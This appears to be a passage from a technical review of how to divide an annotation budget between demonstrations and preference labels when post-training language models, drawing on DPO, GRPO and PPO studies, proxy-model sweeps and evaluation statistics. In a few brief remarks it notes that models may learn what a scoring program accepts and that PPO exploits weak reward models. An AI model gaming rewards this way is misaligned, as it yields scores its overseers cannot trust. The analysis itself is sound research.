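The team then read 50 answers from each model. They checked whether the final answer was right, whether the model reasoned in several steps, and whether it used the exact format of the training data, a numbered list of steps with the bare result on the last line. The base model often gave a one-word answer, although its instructions asked for steps. After DPO on 10,000 preference labels, it reasoned in steps more often, but it didn't learn the format and its accuracy hardly rose. With 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 preference labels, it reasoned in steps and learned the format.

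One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice that, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200. After DPO alone, it wrote a numbered list that repeated the same meaningless line about the total cost. After training on 1,000 demonstrations alone, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. Only the model with both kinds of training got $104. In this example, the demonstrations taught the model how to lay out a solution, and the preference labels helped it get the content right.

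Average lengths fit this account. Training solutions averaged 457 characters, and outputs from the model with both kinds of training averaged 446. The base model's outputs averaged 289, and DPO alone raised that to 568, mostly by adding rambling text.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's reference policy. Without SFT, the reference is the base model, which rarely writes out its reasoning, and DPO penalizes the policy for moving away from it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so an answer that the base model almost never gives needs a much higher reward to become common.

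Suppose the base model is a million times more likely to give a short answer than a worked solution. For the trained policy to give them equally often, the reward of the worked solution must be higher by

$$\beta\ln(10^6)\approx 1.4\quad\text{when }\beta=0.1.$$

With $\beta=0.01$, a gap of 0.14 is enough. If the penalty is the obstacle, lowering $\beta$ should help. The team tried this with 1,000 and with 10,000 preference labels, and accuracy rose only slightly, so the penalty is probably only part of the explanation.

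The way the team made the mathematics pairs may also be part of the explanation. Both answers in each pair came from a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so most were presumably worked solutions. If one-word answers never appear as the rejected answer, the data contains no examples that would train the base model to stop giving them. The pairs were also close to on-policy for a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations, which gave that model an advantage in the comparison.

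This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it doesn't change the practical advice. A team that had bought no demonstrations couldn't have made those pairs. It would have had to ask annotators to choose between two answers from the base model, which in mathematics would often be two numbers with no working. Wang and colleagues also found that spending nothing on demonstrations consistently did worse than the other splits when they varied prices. But their mathematics experiments used the same preference dataset, so they aren't an independent check on that task.

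"Less than 10% of the budget" refers to the share of examples rather than money. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference label, a mix of 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 labels puts 53% of the money into demonstrations. At those prices, a team that spent 10% of its money on demonstrations would get about one for every 90 labels, which is close to the 1% condition.

### What different prices do to the split

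Nearly all of these results are based on the assumption that a demonstration and a preference label cost the same. To see what happens when the costs differ, Raghavendra and colleagues plotted the results for mathematics and instruction following against cost instead of the number of examples. They used five price ratios, but only one, 2 to 1, came from their own bills. Changing the price ratio changes what a finished model cost but not its quality, so a split can gain or lose its advantage without any new training.

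The table shows the cost of 5,000 examples when the cheaper kind of label costs $0.001, as in the team's calculations for AI-written data. Human labels would cost hundreds or thousands of times more.

| Price of a demonstration : price of a preference label | 25% demonstrations | 75% demonstrations | 100% demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | $16.25 | $38.75 | $50.00 |
| 5 : 1 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
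| 2 : 1 | $6.25 | $8.75 | $10.00 |
| 1 : 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 : 5 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

When a demonstration costs 10 times as much as a preference label, a team that buys only demonstrations pays three times as much as one that buys the same number of examples with 25% demonstrations, and it gets a worse model except at small budgets. When a preference label costs five times as much as a demonstration, buying only demonstrations costs a quarter as much as the mixture, so the team could buy 20,000 demonstrations for the price of a 5,000-example mixture. In the measured results, demonstrations alone were worthwhile at small budgets or when they were much cheaper than preference labels. Otherwise, some initial SFT followed by mostly preference labels worked better.

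In ordinary chat, it is hard to imagine a human demonstration costing only a fifth as much as a preference label, because writing a good answer nearly always takes longer than choosing one. This 1 to 5 ratio could arise if demonstrations already exist, for example in a company's archive of answers to customers, while paid specialists have to provide every preference label. A team with such an archive should use it first.

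Wang and colleagues tested cost ratios between demonstrations and preference labels from 1 to 1 up to 10 to 1, and varied the share of money instead of the share of examples. As demonstrations became more expensive, the curves for different shares moved closer together. When demonstrations are expensive, a buyer can therefore give more weight to practical matters such as which annotators are available.

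### How far these results carry

Several features of the experiment could have biased its results towards one kind of label. GPT-4o judged the outputs for summarization and helpfulness, and an AI judge doesn't always rank models as people do. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a simulator for research on human feedback, human judges gave a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations a higher win rate than one trained on 52,000 (44.3% to 40.7% against the same opponent). The simulated judges ranked the two the other way round (36.7% to 39.2%). These gaps are small, and the human and simulated rankings agreed closely across all the methods tested. But differences between splits are often just as small, so an AI judge could easily pick the wrong split.

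Wang and colleagues scored summaries by how much of their wording overlapped with a reference, and helpfulness with a small reward model, rather than using GPT-4o as a judge. Neither measure is as good as a panel of people, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

The preference labels for helpfulness probably contained fewer errors than labels a team would buy. Raghavendra and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with the lowest-rated, so the difference was usually large. Annotators who compare two samples from the same model see many close calls and make more errors. Purchased preference labels would therefore be less valuable than the experiment suggests.

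AI-written data is less of a concern for the mathematics demonstrations. The team compared GPT-4o's solutions with GSM8K's original human-written ones and found that accuracy differed slightly but improved equally with more data. They had no human preference labels for mathematics, so they could not compare GPT-4o's scores with human judgments.

LoRA may have put demonstrations at a disadvantage. Raghavendra and colleagues used rank 32 for the added matrices in both stages, and the rank limits how much training can change the model. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the rank separately for SFT and reinforcement learning, in models that pick drug targets from gene-activity data. SFT worked better at rank 64 or 256 than at 16, whereas reinforcement learning gained little beyond 16. If the same holds for chat and mathematics,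 rank 32 was ample for the preference stage but too low for the demonstrations, and the best split might include a somewhat higher share of demonstrations when all the weights are trained.

The choice of test probably has the opposite effect. Every model was tested on the task it was trained on, which is where demonstrations look best. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, more SFT steadily improved accuracy on the kind of mathematics in the training data, but results on other reasoning tasks, such as reading tables or predicting a program's output, fluctuated and sometimes fell. A general assistant has to handle requests that its training data doesn't cover, so a team building one should be wary of a demonstration share tuned on a single familiar benchmark.

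### When reinforcement learning replaces DPO

A policy that generates its own answers could behave differently from one that learns offline with DPO, particularly in a cold start, because it can build on the few good answers it happens to produce. Fesser and colleagues tested this with GRPO on the task of predicting protein function. They split 20,000 examples between SFT and GRPO in eight ways and measured results on familiar species and on two species excluded from training. The scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed functions and false ones.

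| Demonstration share | Familiar species | New species |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40% | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 60% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| 80% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.318 |

The best share, 20%, is close to the 25% that did well with DPO, and both extremes are again poor. The scores don't fall smoothly between 25% and 60%, which suggests that a difference of 0.01 may be noise, so 20% and 25% are effectively tied. GRPO without demonstrations worked far better than SFT alone here, the reverse of the DPO result in mathematics. The score jumps from 0.277 to 0.882 when the last 4,000 examples go to GRPO, an increase so large that part of it may come from the model learning what the scoring program accepts.

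However, this experiment divides a different kind of budget, because each GRPO example is a question with a known answer that a program can check, and nobody compares two responses. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs, which showed the same broad pattern as their DPO runs, have a similar limitation. Their rewards were the same measures they later used to test the models. For helpfulness, the measure was a reward model that someone else had already trained, so the budget didn't count the preference labels behind it.

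A result from Qi and colleagues partly contradicts the advice to buy few demonstrations. They divided 100,000 mathematics examples between SFT and PPO, with a program again checking the answers. Accuracy on mathematics rose with the share used as demonstrations until that share reached about 70%. On other kinds of reasoning, models did better when a larger share went to PPO.

The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves, which solved only 12.8% of the mathematics problems after SFT and 17.5% after PPO. Llama 3.1 8B can already do a good deal of grade-school mathematics and mainly needs to learn how to present it, so 1,000 demonstrations are plenty. A model that can't yet do the mathematics has to learn it from the demonstrations, and it rarely produces a right answer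 for PPO to reward. A team should therefore sample some answers from its base model before deciding how to split the budget. If almost none are right, a split based on results from stronger models will probably put too little into demonstrations.

Fesser and colleagues saw the same conflict between familiar and unfamiliar tests when they divided training time instead of data. Their models made eight passes over a small set of gene-activity examples. With SFT in all eight, Qwen3-1.7B got 86.1% right on familiar diseases and 56.8% on a new one. With one pass of SFT and seven of GRPO, it got 81.9% and 77.7%. The labels were the same in both cases, so the result doesn't directly show which kind of data to buy, but it supports the view that a narrow test overstates the value of demonstrations.

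Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied the division mathematically. Their model makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT corrects each decision separately, with occasional wrong labels. Reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all the decisions are right, so if each is right with probability $P$, the model gets a reward with probability

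$$P^T.$$

With six decisions and pure guessing, that happens in 1.6% of attempts. If SFT first raises $P$ to 80%, it happens in 26%, about 17 times as often. A few demonstrations can thus shorten the long stretch in which the model learns almost nothing. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, OLMo-2 1B, on GSM8K.

They then calculated how best to divide compute between SFT and reinforcement learning. At small budgets, SFT alone was best, as Raghavendra and colleagues had found for label budgets. As compute increased, the best share for reinforcement learning rose and then fell. That share was larger when the demonstrations were noisier.

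The rise and fall is a reason not to extend the measured trend far beyond 20,000 examples, where the best share for preference labels might stop growing. But the calculation divides compute rather than labels, and it assumes that only the demonstrations contain errors, not the rewards. Since people often disagree about which of two answers is better, a version with noisy rewards would presumably favour reinforcement learning less.

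### With a reward model and human judges

There is least evidence about how to split the budget for the pipeline that InstructGPT made famous, which uses human preference labels, a separate reward model and PPO. The best comparison is still in *AlpacaFarm*, which started with LLaMA 7B trained on 10,000 demonstrations. *AlpacaFarm* trained one version on 42,000 more demonstrations. For another, it used 10,000 human preference labels on the model's own answers to train a reward model, then ran PPO on 20,000 unlabeled prompts. People compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

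| Training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 preference labels and PPO | 55.1% |

With 805 instructions, the drop from 44.3% to 40.7% could be chance, but the rise to 55.1% is too large to be chance. The preference labels cost $3,000, or $0.30 each, and came from crowdworkers paid a median of $21 an hour. Even at $0.50 each, 42,000 human-written demonstrations would have cost $21,000, and that many demonstrations brought no improvement here.

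The comparison favours preference labels in one respect, because text-davinci-003 both wrote the demonstrations and served as the opponent in the test. A model that imitates its opponent perfectly wins half the time, so training on these demonstrations alone could hardly push the win rate past 50%. Expert-written demonstrations would have allowed a higher win rate. The result is strong evidence against buying more demonstrations of the same quality, and Meta reached roughly the same conclusion with Llama 2. It is weaker evidence against buying better demonstrations.

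The comparison also covers only three splits. *AlpacaFarm* doesn't include a run with, say, 2,000 demonstrations and 18,000 preference labels, so it can't identify the best split. The GRPO and PPO experiments don't fill this gap, because none of them spent part of the budget on preference labels to train a reward model. Labels for a reward model might be worth more than labels for DPO, since a reward model can grade any number of new answers. They might also be worth less at small budgets, because a reward model trained on too few labels gives scores that PPO soon exploits. In *AlpacaFarm*, win rates rose and then fell as training increased the reward model's score.

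A team may also be able to derive a reward from its demonstrations. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) compares the SFT model with the base model it came from and gives an answer a high reward if SFT has made it more likely. PPO can then train the policy on prompts that no one has labelled. On Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, this beat SFT across a range of benchmarks without any new human annotation, and additional prompts improved it further. For a small team that can't afford both kinds of label, this means that spending only on demonstrations gives up less than the DPO experiments suggest. The method also gives a fairer baseline for any test of preference labels, which should have to beat the best use of a team's existing demonstrations.

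## Finding the split with a small model first

Training a large model at several demonstration shares to find the best one multiplies the compute needed. It takes less compute to compare the shares on a proxy model, a small model from the same family, and apply the result to the large one. Wang and colleagues tested whether the result transfers.

### A range of good shares

Because many splits score nearly alike, they looked for a near-optimal region instead of a single best share. It contains every share whose result lies within a stated percentage of the best one:

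$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B)=\Big\{r\in[0,1]:\;P(N,r,B)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(N,r',B)\Big\}.$$

$P(N,r,B)$ is the score of a model with $N$ parameters after training with budget $B$ and demonstration share $r$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best share gives 60% accuracy and the tolerance is 5%, the region includes every share that gives at least 57%.

The team measured the region for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on all four tasks and with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. For mathematics and instruction following, they also tested the newer Qwen 3 family and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. With DPO and a 10% tolerance, the region on most tasks covered 55–75% of the range from no demonstrations to all demonstrations. GRPO gave similar results on Llama, but they fluctuated more, mainly on helpfulness. These measurements used only five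 shares, but repeating them with nine on mathematics and summarization gave similar widths.

The region generally widened as models grew. Part of the widening is arithmetic, since 10% of a score of 80 is 8 points and 10% of a score of 20 is 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that large models are less sensitive to the split.

### From the small model to the large one

To measure how well the region carries over, they took all the shares that were near-optimal on the small model and counted the fraction that were also near-optimal on the large one. With a tolerance of zero, which means carrying over the exact winner, the result was inconsistent, particularly for Qwen 2.5. A tolerance of a few percent made it much more reliable. They turned this into a procedure:

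1. Train the smallest model of the family at shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, using the full budget planned for the large model.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%.
3. Find the lowest and highest shares within the tolerance, and use their midpoint for the large model.

Suppose the small model scores 41, 60, 58, 55 and 50 at the five shares. With a 5% tolerance, the threshold is 57, so only the 25% and 50% shares pass and the midpoint is 37.5%. With a 10% tolerance, the threshold falls to 54, so the 75% share also passes and the midpoint moves to 50%. The midpoint is a safer choice than the top-scoring share if the region shifts slightly between models, but a looser tolerance can move it further from that share.

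On the 1- to 8-billion-parameter models, the chosen share met the tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases at 5% and 97.1% at 10%. These figures mean little without a rival, because a wide region is easy to hit. The obvious rival is to split every budget in half. For three combinations of model family and task, Wang and colleagues compared how often shares from the small model and a fixed share of 50% fell in the larger model's region:

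| Family and task | Tolerance | Shares from the small model | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the stricter tolerance, the small model is clearly worth using. But a fixed 50% is a weak baseline, because 25% did well in the earlier experiments. The comparison doesn't include a fixed 25%, which might have come much closer.

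At $1.25 per GPU-hour, five runs of 10,000 examples on a 1-billion-parameter model take about 100 minutes and cost $2.10, the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Sweeping on the small model and then doing the final run on the larger one takes 200 minutes, compared with 500 for a full sweep on the larger model, and saves about $6. A team whose final model has only 8 billion parameters might as well test the shares on it directly. A small proxy model starts to matter for models of 70 billion parameters or more, or for reinforcement learning with long tasks, but the evidence doesn't cover either case.

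### The sweep needs labels too

Wang and colleagues count only computing in the cost of the search, because they used existing datasets. A team that has to buy its labels would pay much more. The run with a share of 100% needs a full budget of demonstrations and the run with a share of 0% needs a full budget of preference labels, so following the procedure exactly would mean spending the budget twice before training the final model.

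One way around this is to run the sweep on AI-written data. At the GPT-4o prices reported earlier, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference labels cost $34. Nobody has shown that the best split for AI-written data is also the best for human data, and the two probably contain different errors.

The team can also run a smaller sweep on labels it will use anyway. Suppose it tests shares of 25%, 50% and 75% with a third of the budget per run. No run needs more than a quarter of the budget (three quarters of a third) for either kind of label. The team can therefore spend a quarter on demonstrations and a quarter on preference labels, reuse these labels in all three runs, and keep the other half of the budget until it sees the results. It can then choose any final share from 25% to 75% and still use every label.

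This works best for large budgets. In the earlier $60,000 example, the pilot run with a share of 75% would have only 750 demonstrations and 2,500 preference labels, fewer than the 5,000 examples at which Wang and colleagues found stable results. The best share of preference labels also tends to grow with the budget, so a team in doubt should lean slightly towards preference labels when it spends the second half.

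### How a flat region can hide a large waste

A wide near-optimal region can be consistent with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that a good split can match a bad one that uses two to five times as much data. Scores rise slowly with data, so a small drop in score can be equivalent to losing many labels.

Researchers have measured how slowly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, found that the loss on translation and summarization falls as a power of the number of fine-tuning examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fitted a similar law to benchmark scores:

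$$P=a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $D$ is the number of demonstrations and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The law predicts an accuracy of 48% after 1,000 demonstrations, and the team measured 46.5%. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/7.66}$, a gain of less than 10%.

Now suppose a poor split scores a fraction $\varepsilon$ below the best split of the same budget. The best split could have reached that lower score with fewer labels, $D'$ instead of $D$:

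$$\Big(\frac{D'}{D}\Big)^{1/b}=1-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{D'}{D}=(1-\varepsilon)^b.$$

The poor split therefore wastes a fraction $1-(1-\varepsilon)^b$ of the labels:

| Task (Llama 3 8B) | $b$ | Labels wasted when the score is 5% lower | Labels wasted when it is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 32% | 55% |
| Instruction following | 11.90 | 46% | 71% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 70% | 92% |

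On instruction following, a team with $60,000 that accepts a score 10% below the best may be wasting about $43,000 worth of labels. A split that is "near-optimal" in model quality can therefore be a very poor use of the budget.

We can use the same law to estimate how much of the earlier finding fits inside the region. A split that wastes half the labels lowers the score by 9% in mathematics and 6% in instruction following, both within the 10% tolerance. A split that wastes three quarters of them lowers the score by 17% and 11%, both outside the tolerance. If scores are already near a ceiling, though, even wasting three quarters of the labels may barely lower them.

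The calculation is rough because the law comes from SFT alone, while the table assumes that a mixture of demonstrations and preference labels follows the same curve. The law also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact exponent. A team that wants to waste no more than 10% of its labels would need a tolerance of about 1.4% in mathematics and 0.9% in instruction following, far stricter than the recommended 5–10%.

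Wang and colleagues used the LoRA shortcut in all their runs, which may also have made the region look flatter than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA generally gained less from additional data than models with all their weights trained. If scores depend less on data, they also depend less on how a team divides it. A team that trains all of a model's weights would probably find a somewhat narrower region.

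### How far to trust the proxy

The success rates of 94.3% and 97.1% come from the same runs the procedure was based on. Nobody has yet fixed the procedure in advance and tried it on a new task or model family. The number of cases may also be small, since 33 and 34 successes out of 35 would give these percentages (or 66 and 68 out of 70), and cases that differ only in budget aren't independent. A new project could easily see more failures.

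Wang and colleagues also trained most configurations only once. They repeated the Llama mathematics and summarization runs with three random seeds, which changed the choice and order of training examples, and the overall pattern held. This supports the claim that the region is wide, but one run per share is weak evidence for where it begins and ends.

I'd be most wary of the results for helpfulness.

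The score there comes from a reward model, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing about the models but would put nearly every share within 10% of the best. Even without such a shift, a tolerance set as a percentage of the score can hide most of what training achieved. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 after it, so a 10% tolerance accepts any share that reaches 2.07, less than a quarter of the improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the wide region here partly reflects a model with little left to gain. Measuring the tolerance as a percentage of the improvement over the starting model would avoid both problems.

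They did test a different margin, a fixed number of points set as a percentage of the smallest model's best score. On Qwen, the range of near-optimal shares still widened with model size. On Llama mathematics, it narrowed, reaching a single share for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest Llama scores so low at mathematics that 10% of its score is a tiny margin for the largest. In three of the four combinations tested, near-optimal shares still carried over far better than the single best share. The exception was Llama mathematics, where the single best share was the same at every size and carried over unusually well.

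The region also depends on prices. It widens when demonstrations are expensive, but it nearly vanishes when the preference stage is the dearer one. Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama mathematics by treating GPU time as the budget, with a DPO example costing twice as much as an SFT example:

| Model size | Width at 2% tolerance | Width at 5% | Width at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
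| 3 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

A width of 0 means that only one of the tested shares was good enough. The right share was the same at every model size, so tests on the small model still identified it. A team that owns an archive of demonstrations and pays specialists for comparisons is in a similar position, so it shouldn't assume that any sensible split will do.

### When small models point the wrong way

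*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against small-model proxies. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on the same grade-school mathematics questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT reached 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and SFT only 76.4%, from a starting score of 75.8%. Someone who tested only the small model would have bought demonstrations for the large one, where they added almost nothing.

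This reversal is less damaging to the procedure than it looks. Li applied each method alone to models that had already been through alignment training, so the experiment compares only the two ends of the range, not the mixtures in between. Answer format also explains part of the reversal, since the 7-billion-parameter SFT model lost 3.9 points of accuracy to correct answers in the wrong format. Still, a team whose small model does best with an extreme share should check that share on the large model before buying the labels.

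Research on pretraining data gives a rough idea of how often small models predict the better choice for a larger one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and found that ranking the collections at 150 million parameters identified the better of two for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Fitting curves through several small sizes did no better than ranking at one size. At small sizes, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer often predicted the winner better than its percentage of correct answers. The same measure would suit a small proxy that gets most questions wrong.

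The size gap between the small and large models also matters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the choice of training data generally affects both similarly, even when the large model uses 175 times as much compute, but that much smaller proxies sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues tested at most a ninefold gap in parameters, from 1.5 to 14 billion.

Training settings can also make a small model's results misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in learning rate can reverse which of two pretraining datasets looks better. They recommend training the proxy with a very low learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between a small model and a tuned larger one above 0.95. This may not suit a sweep over demonstration shares, because DPO already uses a low rate, and lowering it further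 could leave the preference labels with hardly any effect. A simpler precaution is to repeat the sweep at a second learning rate. The main findings of the proxy procedure study held when the rate was doubled for instruction following on Llama.

### How many test labels it takes

All of this assumes that the team can tell a good split from a slightly worse one, which takes more test data than most people expect. Raghavendra and colleagues measured win rates on 500 prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

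$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 4.4\text{ percentage points}.$$

A split that wins 52% of the time and one that wins 50% are indistinguishable on such a test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a gap of size $\delta$. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gap, and with separate prompts for the two models, it becomes

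$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.25+0.25)}{\delta^2}.$$

Each 0.25 is the variance of one model's wins and losses. For a gap of 2 points, $n$ is about 9,800 prompts per model, or 19,600 human judgments in all.

Pairing reduces this number. If both models answer the same prompts, an easy prompt raises both results and a hard one lowers both, so subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels these effects. If the two sets of results have a correlation of $\kappa$, the number of prompts falls to $(1-\kappa)\,n$. Models trained on overlapping data should have highly correlated results, but disagreement between human judges limits the correlation. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, even identical answers rated by two different judges would have a correlation of only $2\times0.73-1=0.46$.

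Showing a judge the two models' answers side by side and asking which is better reduces the work further, because each prompt needs one judgment instead of two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model that beats a reference 51% of the time should beat one that does so 49% of the time in about 52% of direct comparisons, so the gap to detect is still 2 points, now measured from 50%.

| Test for a gap of 2 points | Prompts | Human judgments | Cost at $2 each |
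|---|---|---|---|
| Each model against a reference, separate prompts | 19,600 | 19,600 | $39,200 |
| Each model against a reference, same prompts | 5,300 | 10,600 | $21,200 |
| The two models against each other | 4,900 | 4,900 | $9,800 |

The cheapest test would take 16% of a $60,000 budget, but it can be worth the money. If win rates rise with data as slowly as instruction-following scores do, a drop from 50% to 48% is equivalent to wasting about 38% of the labels, or $23,000. Detecting a 5-point gap takes only about 790 direct comparisons, which cost less than $1,600. A team should decide which gap it cares about and set aside money for the test before buying training data. It can't reuse its training labels for the test, because the model has already learned from them.

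Tests that a program can grade need no human judgments, but they may be too small to detect a gap the size of the tolerance. With 1,319 test questions, GSM8K can reliably detect a gap of about 3.8 points between two models near 60% accuracy with a correlation of 0.5, but a 5% tolerance at that level is only 3 points. Sampling several answers to each question helps and requires only more computing. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. An AI judge can also screen the shares cheaply, but its scores may rise while the model's abilities fall, so people should still judge the last two candidates.

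Some common mistakes make a test look more precise than it is. Questions about the same passage aren't independent, and Miller found that allowing for this can triple the standard error. According to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. Comparing five shares also takes ten pairwise comparisons, each of which can produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among all ten raises the number of prompts needed by about 70%. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles paired comparisons, grouped questions and corrections for multiple comparisons.

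More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Li found a standard deviation of 2 points between DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, though from only two runs, and about 0.6 at 1.5 billion. To detect a 2-point gap reliably, a team would need about 16 runs per share if the standard deviation is 2, but only two if it is 0.6. On a 1-billion-parameter proxy, a run costs about 42 cents, so 16 runs at each of five shares would cost about $34. The extra runs don't require more human judgments, because the team can divide the same prompts among them. The team should also check that changing the seed changes the result, because Li found that a software fault had made supposedly different runs identical, which would make any result look perfectly repeatable.

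The share that scores best in a noisy comparison has probably been a little lucky, so its score on the prompts used to choose it will be too high on average. The team needs some unused prompts to measure how good the final model is.

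## Choosing demonstrations that later training can build on

A team that has decided how much to spend on demonstrations still has to choose which ones to buy and how long to train on them. The choices that give the highest score after SFT are the right ones if training ends there, but they may not produce the best final model if preference training or reinforcement learning follows.

The later stages select among answers the policy produces, so they need those answers to differ. Suppose two models each get half of a set of mathematics problems right. The first always solves the same half and fails the rest, while the second solves each problem on half of its attempts. GRPO can't improve the first model, because its answers to any one problem all earn the same reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the second model almost always produces both right and wrong answers, so training can push it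 towards solving every problem. Preference labelling also needs varied answers, because an annotator can't usefully choose between two that are nearly identical.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is right, separates these models even though their ordinary accuracy is the same. Both score 50% on pass@1, but on pass@64 the rigid model still scores 50% and the erratic one nearly 100%.

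SFT can make a model's outputs less varied. If the data contains $m$ different solutions to a prompt, once each, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives each solution a probability of $1/m$. With only one solution, the loss is lowest when the model produces that exact text every time. A single pass over the data usually leaves the model far from this extreme, but each further pass brings it closer.

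### When a better SFT score gives a worse final model

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on mathematics solutions written by stronger models, then trained them with GRPO on problems with checkable answers. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

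In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a Llama model trained on varied demonstrations without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained repeatedly on fewer demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied demonstrations scored 5.94% higher. Some of the repeated runs also used a higher learning rate, so variety may not explain the whole reversal. Such a reversal is also not typical. Across one set of Llama models, scores before and after reinforcement learning tended to rise together, but the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

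Training on half the demonstrations for two passes usually gave higher scores than training on all of them once, both before and after reinforcement learning. A team that can afford only half the demonstrations it wanted should therefore try a second pass before asking for more money. Further passes are riskier. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising through four passes, but its final score, after reinforcement learning, stopped improving after two. Qwen3's final score fell with more SFT, even though SFT had raised its score before reinforcement learning.

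Short demonstrations were misleading in the same way. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during SFT, probably because these solutions resembled what the models already wrote. After reinforcement learning, however, these models did worse than models trained on a random selection. Qwen3 did best after training on the longest solutions or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest. A flat fee per demonstration encourages writers to be brief, so a buyer who pays one should check that lengths still vary.

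Qi and colleagues tested a wider range, training their 1-billion-parameter model for 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 demonstrations. Accuracy on familiar mathematics levelled off at about eight passes, while accuracy on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four and then declined. The gain from reinforcement learning also shrank with more passes, as it had with more examples. A model that starts higher has less left to gain, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that SFT did damage. The reversals in final scores that Kang and colleagues found are stronger evidence of damage.

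*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for such reversals. A demonstration may contain correct steps that the policy would rarely take on its own. During reinforcement learning, the policy continues from its own partial answers, so what it learned about those steps may be of little use. The paper reweights the SFT loss to correct for the difference between the source of the demonstrations and the policy. This raised pass@8 by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Reweighting takes some compute but no new labels, so a team can try it on demonstrations it already has.

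### When to stop

Running reinforcement learning from every candidate model would show which is the best starting point, but one of Kang and colleagues' runs could take five days. They looked for faster measurements, taken after SFT, that predict how the models will rank after reinforcement learning. The table shows the rank correlation between each measurement and the final score, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

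| Measured after SFT | Llama, choosing passes and number of examples | Mistral, same choice | Llama, choosing between datasets | Mistral, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

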